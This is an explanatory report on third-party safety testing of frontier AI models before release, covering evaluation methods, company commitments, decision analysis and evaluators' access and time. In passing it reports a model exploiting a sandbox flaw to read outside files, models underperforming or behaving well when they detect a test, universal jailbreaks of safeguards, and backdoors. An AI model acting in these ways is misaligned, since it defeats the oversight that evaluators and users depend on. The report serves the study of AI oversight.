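# Third-party evaluation results and the decision to release a frontier AI model

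## What third-party evaluations are and who decides on a release

A third-party evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or of its safeguards, by an organisation outside the company that built the model. Government institutes, non-profits and private firms run such tests on the most capable models, often in the last weeks before release. OpenAI and Anthropic say that the results inform their release decisions. The company itself decides whether to offer the model to everyone, restrict it to certain customers, delay it or withhold it, and there are few rules about what it must do when a result is bad.

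*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that is at most a year behind the best existing systems on a wide range of capability benchmarks, so the threshold changes whenever a better model appears. Frontier models are hard to test because they are general-purpose. The same model drafts contracts, writes software and explains virology, and neither its developer nor an outside tester can list in advance everything a user might get it to do.

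### What an evaluation measures

An evaluator typically gives a model questions or staged scenarios and analyses its responses, according to NPR's September 2026 report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. What evaluators look for varies considerably.

Some tests measure dangerous capability, meaning how much the model could help someone do serious harm if it had no safeguards. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute's account of its first year of testing, describes the main methods. The method that needs the fewest resources is a set of questions, with a second model grading the answers against experts' marking schemes. In "capture the flag" exercises, the model has to find a hidden item on a target computer. Domain experts also probe the model by hand, and "uplift" studies compare people who have AI help with people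 who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute warned against making strong claims based on the automated tests alone.

A figure from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the problem. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test where human experts averaged 0.221. The model plainly beat the experts at answering the questions, which is still some way from showing that a novice with the model could produce a virus. (Anthropic ran this test itself, using questions from outside organisations, so it is not a third-party evaluation in the strict sense.)

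Other tests examine how a model tends to behave, including whether it does things nobody asked for, such as deceiving users, exceeding its permissions, or deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated it low in severity.

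Finally, in a safeguard test, evaluators try to break the protections that a company puts around a capable model, such as trained refusals or filters that block dangerous requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that when UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable way around the safeguards.

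Capability tests and safeguard tests call for different versions of the same model. Refusals lower capability scores, because a model that refuses a question gets no credit even if it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company has likewise given outside biology and cybersecurity testers versions with and without safeguards. A safeguard test, by contrast, is useful only to the extent that the tested configuration matches the one the public will get.

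Even together, these tests do not certify that a system is safe. UK AISI wrote that the science was too new for an independent evaluation to give confident assurance of this, and described its results as a snapshot of capabilities and weaknesses.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Brundage and colleagues describe an audit, by contrast, as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. The aim is to establish whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets the standards that apply to it. An auditor of an AI company might read governance records and interview staff as well as examine the company's models.

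Brundage and colleagues apply the word "evaluation" to organisations as well as models, and NPR counts checks of a company's safety protocols as evaluations. It is still useful to distinguish testing a model from auditing a company, because they catch different failures. A test can reveal that a model helps with cyberattacks, but not that the company received that result and ignored its own rule for dealing with it. An audit could reveal that, though an auditor who looked only at procedures might miss the cyberattack problem.

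Only some dozens of organisations worldwide do this work, by one estimate that NPR quotes, and they range from government institutes to consultancies. UK AISI is a government institute and can bring national-security expertise to its tests. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists METR's subjects as the automation of AI research, "rogue replication" (a model copying itself and running outside anyone's control) and strategic sabotage. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consultancy, would work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. NPR described the arrangement as the first of its kind.

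### From training to launch

Anthropic's release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 shows the usual order of events. Both are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser limits and goes to vetted users.

While a model is still in training, the company saves versions of it, called snapshots or checkpoints, and begins to test them. Most of this testing happens in-house, and some of it can already restrict how the model is used. For example, OpenAI evaluated GPT-6 Astra's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use the model internally. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls this a "blocking" evaluation. Outside evaluators usually start later, and Anthropic gives them different iterations of the model, with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

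Developers add safeguards in response to test results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a sequence in which a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards, and the developer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Third parties can help assess the model's capabilities and check the safeguards. In practice the process is iterative, because tests lead to fixes that then need more testing.

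The company settles on a release candidate, the version it intends to ship together with its safeguards. Anthropic makes its final risk determination on that version, taking into account the trend across earlier snapshots. Someone inside the company then approves the release. It can be unclear from outside who that is, because companies' published safety frameworks sometimes do not clearly assign decision authority, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The company publishes its system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, alongside the release, so the public generally learns of a third-party result after the decision has been made.

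Outside results can arrive at almost any of these steps. Early results leave the most room for changes, but they describe a model that will keep changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reported in September that OpenAI would allow outside testing at this earlier stage. OpenAI did not name a partner or set terms at first. By November, OpenAI had signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

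Testing late in development examines something close to the final product but leaves little time before launch. UK AISI estimated one to two weeks for its lightest tier of automated tests, including quality checks and reporting, and several weeks for its deepest. A deep test that starts on the release candidate will therefore finish after the launch unless the company waits. Fixes made after a test also change the system that was tested. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, and that its own outside testing campaigns confirmed this for the severe cases, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration before release. Its finding applied to an earlier version of the safeguards than the one the public received. A result that arrives after launch can still lead to a patch or a withdrawal, but it can no longer inform the original decision.

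The company makes the decision at each of these points, including whether an outside test takes place. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. When outsiders do test, the companies describe the effect in careful terms that are compatible with any decision. Anthropic says evaluators' input "contributes to" its launch decision-making, and OpenAI says it helps "to inform" deployment decisions.

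### Four strengths of link between result and decision

How much this matters depends on what companies do with bad results, and there is little public record of that. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, found no public record of a specific and proportionate company response to 154 of 179 significant-risk findings.

Rules and promises differ in how strictly they tie a release decision to an evaluation result. To illustrate the differences, suppose a company plans to launch a model on the 30th of the month. On the 16th, an outside evaluator reports that a single reusable prompt defeats the safeguards, and that with this prompt the model gave working help with breaking into a hospital's network in 14 of 20 attempts.

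Under a **disclosure-only** rule, the company has to make the finding public. It complies fully by adding a paragraph to the system card with the figure of 14 in 20, and it launches on the 30th with the weakness still there.

Under a **duty to consider**, the people who approve the release must take the finding into account but do not have to show how. They might spend two days on it and conclude that the company's other defences are good enough, or they might skim a summary on the morning of the 30th. An outsider cannot tell which happened, because the launch looks the same either way.

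Under a **duty to respond**, the company must answer the finding in writing by a deadline, say the 26th. It either fixes the problem and describes the fix, or explains why it is leaving things as they are. It might argue, for example, that its monitoring would detect the prompt and close the account within minutes. The company may still launch on the 30th, but it has now made a specific claim about its monitoring that somebody can check and that will look bad later if it was wrong.

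**Conditional release.** A rule set in advance bars the launch until the evaluator finds that no reusable prompt works in more than 1 of 20 attempts. The company patches its safeguards, but when the evaluator repeats the test on the 28th, it finds a prompt that works in 3 of 20 attempts, so the company has to delay the launch. The company can't release a model that has failed, but it still makes every other decision, including whether to withhold a model that passes.

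The strength of the link is separate from its legal force. A legislature could pass a binding law that requires only disclosure, and a company could voluntarily adopt conditional release. Parts of the stronger forms already exist in practice. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst a malicious user could do with it. It then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. A duty to respond would require much the same, but OpenAI did this voluntarily, and the recommendations concerned its methods more than the release itself. The blocking evaluation of GPT-6 Astra resembles conditional release in form, but the company set the test for itself, and the test governed internal use rather than release.

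### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Companies promised outside testing well before several of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, which the White House set out in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies "commit to internal and external red-teaming", which means trying to find weaknesses in their own systems by attacking them or inviting others to do so. They commit to developing a testing regime that includes "drawing on independent domain experts" for all major public releases of models more powerful than those then on the market. They also "commit to publish reports" on their safety evaluations, except for dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to disclose.

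The companies committed to test, draw on outside experts and publish some information. On the scale above, this is only disclosure, and it is incomplete. Nothing in the document obliges a company to change, delay or reconsider a release because of what an outside expert found. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted at the time that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

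Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the text preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies "will" assess the risks of their models before deployment. These assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", with independent third-party evaluators and home governments given as examples of outside evaluators. The duty to consider outside results is weak, because "should" falls short of "will" and each company judges for itself what is appropriate. The companies also undertake to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing risk, so a company that involved no outsiders could meet this commitment by saying so.

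The Seoul text does contain one much stricter pledge, which the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) highlighted: in the extreme, a company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below set thresholds. This is a release condition, but the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and they promise to go ahead "only if they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold. An outside evaluator could report that a model was over the threshold, and the company could disagree and release it without breaking the pledge.

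## When an outside result should change a release decision

The Seoul pledge allows a company to disagree with an evaluator and release its model anyway. That can be the right choice, because evaluators raise false alarms and holding back a safe model has drawbacks too. Value-of-information analysis, a method from decision theory, can help a company decide when a result should change its plan.

### What a test is worth

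Health economists use this method to decide whether another study is worth paying for. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, explain that "information only has value if it changes the decision". Suppose someone has to act without knowing some important fact. They choose the action with the lowest expected loss, meaning the average loss over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. If they run a test first, they can choose differently depending on the result. The value of the test is the amount by which this lowers their expected loss:

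*V* = minₐ E(*L*ₐ) − E(minₐ E(*L*ₐ | *Z*))

Here *L*ₐ is the loss from taking action *a*, and *Z* is the test result. The first term is the expected loss from the best action without a test. For the second term, we find the best action for each possible result, work out its expected loss given that result, and average over the results. If the same action is best whatever the result, the two terms are equal and the test is worth nothing.

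Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a version of this for companies that monitor deployed AI agents. In their model, a firm pays reviewers to score its agent and engineers to repair it. If the firm has no capacity for repairs, or fixed its repair schedule in advance, the scores cannot affect anything and the firm loses what it spent on them. They conclude that nobody can judge an evaluation budget separately from the repair budget. Similarly, a pre-release test is worth more to a company that has left time in its schedule to act on the result.

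### A worked example

Suppose a release candidate has a 4% chance of containing a serious hazard. Releasing a hazardous model does 100 units of harm. The company could instead hold the model back and fix any hazard, which always works but costs 8 units in delay. (These numbers are invented, and the units could be anything that puts harm and delay on the same scale.)

Of 1,000 such models, 40 would be hazardous. Releasing them all untested would do 40 × 100 = 4,000 units of harm, or 4 per model. Holding them all back would lose 8 units per model, so without a test the company should release.

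Now suppose an outside evaluator tests every model. The test flags 80% of the hazardous models (32 of 40) and 10% of the safe ones (96 of 960). Of these 128 flagged models, 25% are hazardous. Releasing a flagged model does 25 units of harm on average, compared with 8 for holding it, so the company should hold it. Of the 872 models that pass, only 8 (about 0.9%) are hazardous, so the company should release any model that passes.

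The delays add 128 × 8 = 1,024 units of loss and the missed hazards add 8 × 100 = 800. The average loss is about 1.8 units per model, down from 4 without the test, a reduction of about 2.2. Three-quarters of the flags are false alarms, but the company should still act on them because a missed hazard causes a much larger loss than an unnecessary delay. Given these losses, the company should hold a model whenever the chance of a hazard is above 8%.

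But if the company intends to release on the planned date whatever the test shows, its average loss stays at 4 and the test is worth nothing for this decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about tests for dangerous capabilities, noting that other priorities may override an accurate result.

A weak test can be worthless even to a company that takes it seriously. Suppose the test catches only 40% of hazards and wrongly flags 20% of safe models. A flag then raises the chance of a hazard from 4% to 7.7%, which is still below the 8% threshold, so the company should still release the model. If it held every flagged model, it would lose 4.06 units on average, slightly more than if nobody had tested. So releasing a model despite an adverse finding doesn't by itself show that a company acted badly, because the right decision depends on how good the test was.

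Even if a company fully believes an evaluator's result from a good test, it may release a model when delay would be better for society. Suppose that, in the original test, the company would bear only a quarter of any harm and people outside it would bear the rest. Releasing a flagged model would then give the company an average loss of 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 units, compared with 8 for delay, so it would release the model. Delay would still be better for society, because the average total loss from release would be 25 units.

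A more accurate test could change the company's decision. When the company bears a quarter of the harm, it will hold a model only if the chance of a hazard is above 32%. A test that still caught 80% of hazards but had only 5% false alarms would raise that chance to 40% for a flagged model, so the company would hold it. Even without a better test, the company would hold a flagged model if releasing it added more than 1.75 units of expected cost, for example from fines or lost customers.

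### Who bears the harm

The figure of a quarter is an assumption, but several economic models support the idea that companies bear too little of the harm. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm choosing how far to deploy AI that brings a risk of security breaches. When part of the loss from a breach falls on outsiders, the firm deploys more than is best for society. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that deploy AI agents without bearing the full social cost of unverified work. According to that paper, legal liability, insurance requirements and disclosure mandates would push firms to spend more on checking. These theoretical results follow fairly directly from the assumption that outsiders share the loss.

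Competition can make the problem worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), where an unsafe launch by one would also ruin its rival. Each company compares launching first with letting the other go first. Ruin would harm it equally whoever caused it, so that harm cancels out of the comparison. One proposed remedy is for the leading company to put money in escrow before it launches and get it back only after a safe deployment. It could lose the money, for instance, if it deployed an unsafe system without independent safety certification.

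*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines how much such distortions affect the industry in practice. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for mandatory insurance against catastrophes. Trout finds that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks, partly because existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. A company can also avoid paying part of a liability by going bankrupt. Based on 2025 finances, Trout thought it very unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay a $20 billion liability, but entirely plausible that many AI start-ups would be.

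Trout nevertheless concluded, with some surprise, that the race for market share seemed at least as important a distortion as inability to pay, because a start-up is more likely to fail by falling behind its competitors than through a rare disaster. The evidence is indirect, including press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority.

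Trout also argues that competition does push companies to prevent frequent failures that put customers off. If that's right, the share of harm a company bears depends on the hazard. It might bear most of the harm from a model that often gets facts wrong, but very little of the harm from one that helps somebody make a biological weapon. Tests for dangerous capabilities mostly concern harms of which the company probably bears a small share.

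The company and society also lose different amounts from a delay. When customers switch to a rival during the delay, the company loses their business, but society loses much less because those customers still get a similar product. But users may also benefit from a model in ways the company can't charge for, and the company has little reason to count those benefits when it considers waiting.

### What the example leaves out

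The example treats the probabilities and harms as known, but in practice they are very uncertain. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to express companies' thresholds for cyber and biological risk in a common unit of expected harm. They multiply the number of attempted attacks in a year by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then adjust the total for how widely the company releases the model. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose many of the other values for illustration. For biological risks, they found too little evidence to propose a number. Nobody could calculate the equivalent of the 8% threshold for a real model with much precision, but a company could still write down its estimates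 for others to criticise.

In practice, the company could also release the model to a limited group first, an option the example leaves out. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this for cybersecurity, with defenders getting the newest model while attackers are still using the previous one. The benefit depends on the capability gap between the two models rather than on how capable the new one is.

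An adverse finding that is too uncertain to justify withholding a model can still justify restricting it. Suppose a limited release gives up 4 units of benefit but cuts the harm from a hazard from 100 units to 10. Before any test, its expected loss is 4.4 units, slightly worse than the 4 for full release. After a flag from the weak test, the expected loss is about 4.8 units for limited release, 7.7 for full release and 8 for withholding the model. The weak test, which was worthless when the only alternative to full release was withholding the model, now changes the decision.

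The calculation also covers only one release of one model. A finding that does not change the launch decision could still help the company train its next model more safely. *From More to Better* (2026) argues that each evaluation should have a clear role in decisions, but not every evaluation needs to determine a launch. For example, a test of one debugging task might only help developers improve a coding agent, while a rare but damaging failure could be enough to block a launch even if average quality had improved.

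*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying which decisions depend on an evaluation before developing it. For a pre-release test, the company could state in advance which results would lead it to hold or restrict the model. The company would then find it harder to dismiss the test as uninformative after a bad result.

### Why the result should come from outside

In this example, an internal test with the same accuracy would be as valuable as the outside one, if the company reported and acted on the result in the same way.

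Conflict of interest is one reason to doubt a developer's own safety tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer judges whether its model is safe enough while also trying to get it to market, which puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off too early. If this pressure led an internal team to dismiss half its flags in good faith, the value of the test would fall by half, from 2.2 units to 1.1. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes further, calling self-evaluation "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". That seems too strong as an argument for outside evaluation, because outside tests can't ensure safety either. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, argue more modestly that companies shouldn't judge their own work. They found that no major developer offered comprehensive protections for third-party evaluation,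 and that company policies often discouraged it.

Outsiders can also bring knowledge that the company lacks. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by UK AISI and CAISI that found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. This is better evidence for outside testing than the theoretical arguments, although fixing a problem is a smaller step than delaying or withholding a model. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which is about reporting flaws in AI systems, adds that there are far more potential evaluators outside a company than inside it, and that outsiders can respond quickly to new issues. Evaluators who work with several companies can also compare them and pass on safeguards that work.

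Outside results also matter for public trust. Customers, investors and insurers can use a result in their own decisions even if it doesn't affect the release. A hospital might choose a different model, for instance. Brundage and colleagues argue that without credible outside checks, careful developers pay more for safety while less careful ones make similar claims at lower cost. But outside results only help if they deserve the trust people put in them.

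### Objections

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. Tests may therefore give false assurance, which can leave a company worse off than if it had not tested. For example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of being hazardous, which is high enough that the company should hold it if there is no test. The company believes that the evaluator's test catches 80% of hazardous models, but these models recognise the test and behave well during it, so it flags only 10% of them, the same share as for safe models. If the company releases every model that passes, its average loss is 9.8, compared with 8 without the test. Testing can't raise the average loss of a company that knows how accurate the test is and acts accordingly.

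Evaluators can therefore reduce the danger by stating clearly what their results support. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, did this with Claude 4.6. The model often stated that it was in a test, and Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment.

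Poorly designed requirements can create false assurance too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. It warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. That is a good reason to design the requirements carefully, but it does not justify ignoring an adverse finding.

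Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI make a more fundamental objection: evaluation regimes shift the burden of proof away from developers. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely this is. The campaigners argue that when experts can't rule out something so bad, developers should have to show that their work is safe before they continue. Evaluation regimes instead let companies carry on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. Public bodies and non-profits then have to find the danger, even though evaluators admit that they can't certify a model as safe. The campaigners also argue that evaluations draw attention and money away from the laws needed to stop a dangerous release.

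The worked example favours release without a test only because the expected harm, a 4% chance of 100 units, is less than the 8 units lost to delay. If the harm were 250 units, untested release would lose 10 units on average, and the company should hold the model by default. The original test would then be worth about 5 units instead of 2.2, because a clean result would allow the company to release a model it would otherwise hold. Testing is therefore compatible with requiring either proof of safety before release or proof of danger before a hold. The burden shifts to the public when a company can treat the absence of an adverse finding as permission to release.

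The US Food and Drug Administration generally requires manufacturers to provide studies of a drug's benefits and side effects before it approves the drug, as Karnofsky (2024) notes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. But he thinks AI's risks are broader and vaguer than those in such industries, and that mature ways of managing them could easily take decades to develop. Delaying AI until then would mean a very long halt, while delaying regulation until then could mean tolerating high risk. He prefers that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them.

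This doesn't refute the campaigners, who may think the risk calls for a long halt. Much of the disagreement is about how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, and testing one model won't settle that. But their objection does describe a real gap in current practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating, before release, developers' decisions that a risk is acceptable.

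Delay also has drawbacks, even when the result is good. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, extended value-of-information analysis to account for them. In their hypothetical examples of chemical toxicity testing, getting a result sooner greatly increased a test's value, even when the quicker test reduced uncertainty less. In the worked example, if waiting for the evaluator's result reduced the test's value by 2 units, only 0.2 of its 2.2 units would remain.

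People may already be in contact with an untested chemical, so harm can continue while regulators wait, but waiting to release a model mostly postpones the benefits to users and the company's revenue. Concern about delay is a good reason to start testing earlier and to run quick tests first, especially as evaluators often get so little time. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss a flag that an evaluator has already raised, because the comparison between 25 units of harm and 8 units of delay already includes the delay. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that if only some companies accept outside scrutiny, the burden may put the more responsible ones at a disadvantage.

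Another worry is that nobody holds evaluators accountable. An evaluator that faces no consequences for false alarms might raise too many. Suppose it still caught 80% of hazardous models but also flagged half of all safe ones. A flagged model would then have only a 6% chance of being hazardous, and the company would be right to release it. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. In a position statement, the European think tank interface similarly calls for the EU's AI Office to oversee evaluators and set up an accreditation scheme. Such oversight matters most when an evaluator's result can block a release. If the company makes the final decision, the evaluator has much less power to abuse, though conflicts of interest could still bias its result.

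It's reasonable to think that a company knows its own model best. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) comes close to this position. It describes risk assessment as the job of internal teams, with outsiders complementing their work "where appropriate", and says developers may bring them in at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. A company has usually seen earlier versions of its model and months of internal test results. If that evidence justified starting with a 1% chance of a hazard instead of 4%, a flag from the original test would raise the chance to only 7.5%, and the company would be right to release.

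A company that releases a model an evaluator has flagged may have better information than the evaluator, or it may be leaving most of the risk to other people. Outsiders can't tell which unless the company explains its decision and shows them the evidence.

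## What evaluators are given and what their results can support

A company that overrules an evaluator may point to weaknesses in the test. Outside tests do have serious weaknesses, and many come from what the company gave the evaluator to work with. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what evaluators are given into access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

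### Access to the model

A recent biology test shows how much access matters. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses what AI models can do in biology, received several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. The versions intended for the public had both trained refusals and classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI had switched off the biology classifiers in another version, and a "railfree", or helpful-only, version had neither protection.

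One of SecureBio's benchmarks measures whether a model will help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the versions with full safeguards refused every request. The railfree version refused none and scored 69.8%, so the underlying model was quite capable of the task. The version without classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them in the same configuration. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

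An evaluator who had only the public configuration would have reported a perfect score. The weakness would still have mattered, because a jailbreak can get past classifiers and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers.

Charnock and colleagues call this kind of testing black-box access. The evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), but can't see inside the model. The main limitation is that nobody can try every prompt, and even a single prompt can take many attempts to produce a dangerous answer. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some question once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

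Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings. For example, the evaluator might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. For a multiple-choice question, this can reveal the chance of each answer from one query instead of hundreds. It helps less when a model reasons at length first, because the answer then depends on reasoning that varies between attempts. The evaluator may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that refusals hide, so it gives a better idea of the worst a user could do. This is especially relevant if users will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

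Evaluators with white-box access can examine and alter a model's internal activity while it runs, for example to look for signs of deception or to see whether disturbing that activity reveals hidden behaviour. Most evidence that this works comes from models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that access to weights and infrastructure is particularly important for finding risks that ordinary queries miss. It welcomed draft EU rules that would give the European Commission access to both, and every level of access that a company's own employees have.

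At the other extreme, an evaluator may get nothing before release, as happened to UK AISI with Mythos 5.1. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. Such an evaluator can test the commercial product later, but the product's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave too little data for a reliable estimate.

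### Information about training and internal tests

Evaluators also interpret results better when they know how the company built and tested the model. If they know which hazardous topics were in the training data, they can guess which abilities to look for. Access to the system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives the model, lets them tell whether the model failed to answer a question because it lacked the knowledge or because it had instructions not to.

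The company's own test results are valuable too, but their usefulness depends on how the company shares them. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI assured it that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This gave METR some information, but an evaluator can't check a bare assurance. With full transcripts, an evaluator could see whether a model did badly at a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the company hadn't tried hard to get it to perform well. But transcripts can contain hazardous details, such as information about particular pathogens. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies redact what isn't essential and give the most sensitive reports only to evaluators with strong security.

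### Time

SecureBio had much less time with an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, than with GPT-6.2. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but it received only four, as NPR found in SecureBio's disclosure. According to the same disclosure, an independent evaluation under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

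| Model | Evaluator | Time | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside evaluators | 1 week | Before release in May 2025 | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and UK AISI | A week or less | Before release in September 2025 | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks | Before release in November 2025 | METR |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 calendar days | 2–9 April 2026 | SecureBio |
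| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | 4 business days (5 agreed) | Before release on 3 September 2026 | NPR; release date from OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | 15 weekdays from first access to final report | 26 October–13 November 2026 | SecureBio |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. None of the tests in the table lasted that long. The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra came closest, but SecureBio received the updated launch candidates on 6 November, only a week before it delivered its final report.

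Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only the obvious problems. They can run existing benchmarks and try familiar attacks, but they usually don't have time to design a new test, build the software that a model needs for a long task, or repeat a test that went wrong. A short window also makes other kinds of access less useful, since an evaluator with four days can make little use of hundreds of pages of internal results.

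Extra access can make up for some of the lost time. An evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities, for example, needs fewer samples for a precise estimate. But some problems, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour), are very hard to find from outputs alone, even with plenty of time and the full training data.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these inputs into three access levels. They believe the levels correspond to the Code's terms for appropriate access ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative"), though they acknowledge that others could read the Code differently.

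Access Level 1 (AL1) consists of black-box access and fairly basic information. Evaluators get more than the public does, including earlier checkpoints, versions without trained refusals, the chain of thought and the ability to switch classifiers off. The company also lists its safeguards and describes how well they perform. An evaluator with AL1 can show that a particular jailbreak works or that the model can do a particular dangerous task. If the evaluator finds nothing, it can offer only basic assurance that there are no obvious problems. Charnock and colleagues consider this adequate for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

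At Access Level 2 (AL2), the evaluator can also fine-tune the model, see word probabilities and observe how the classifiers respond to each prompt. The company also explains its internal test methods in detail. This lets the evaluator make a better-supported estimate of how capable the model is and how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues recommend AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors, and they think companies could provide it today.

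Access Level 3 (AL3) adds white-box access, full internal reports and transcripts, and detailed information about training data. It allows more than 20 business days, while AL1 and AL2 require at least 20. An evaluator that finds no sign of a hazard at this level has much stronger grounds for saying the hazard is absent, because it has looked for hidden abilities as well as visible ones. It can also check the company's claims against the underlying records.

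By this standard, every test in the table gave the evaluator less time than AL1 requires, even where the evaluator had the right versions of the model. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so they may have missed some access that companies gave but did not disclose.

They suggest AL3 for cases where a release decision depends on the evaluation. That makes sense if a company wants to release a model because an evaluator found nothing, but requiring AL3 before a company acts on bad news would be too demanding. If an evaluator with AL1 finds a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards, the company doesn't need a white-box test to confirm the problem.

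### What AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published AEF-1 in 2025. The standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. But evaluators, not AI companies, adopt the standard, so it can't make a company grant that access. In practice, it lets readers see what the evaluator lacked.

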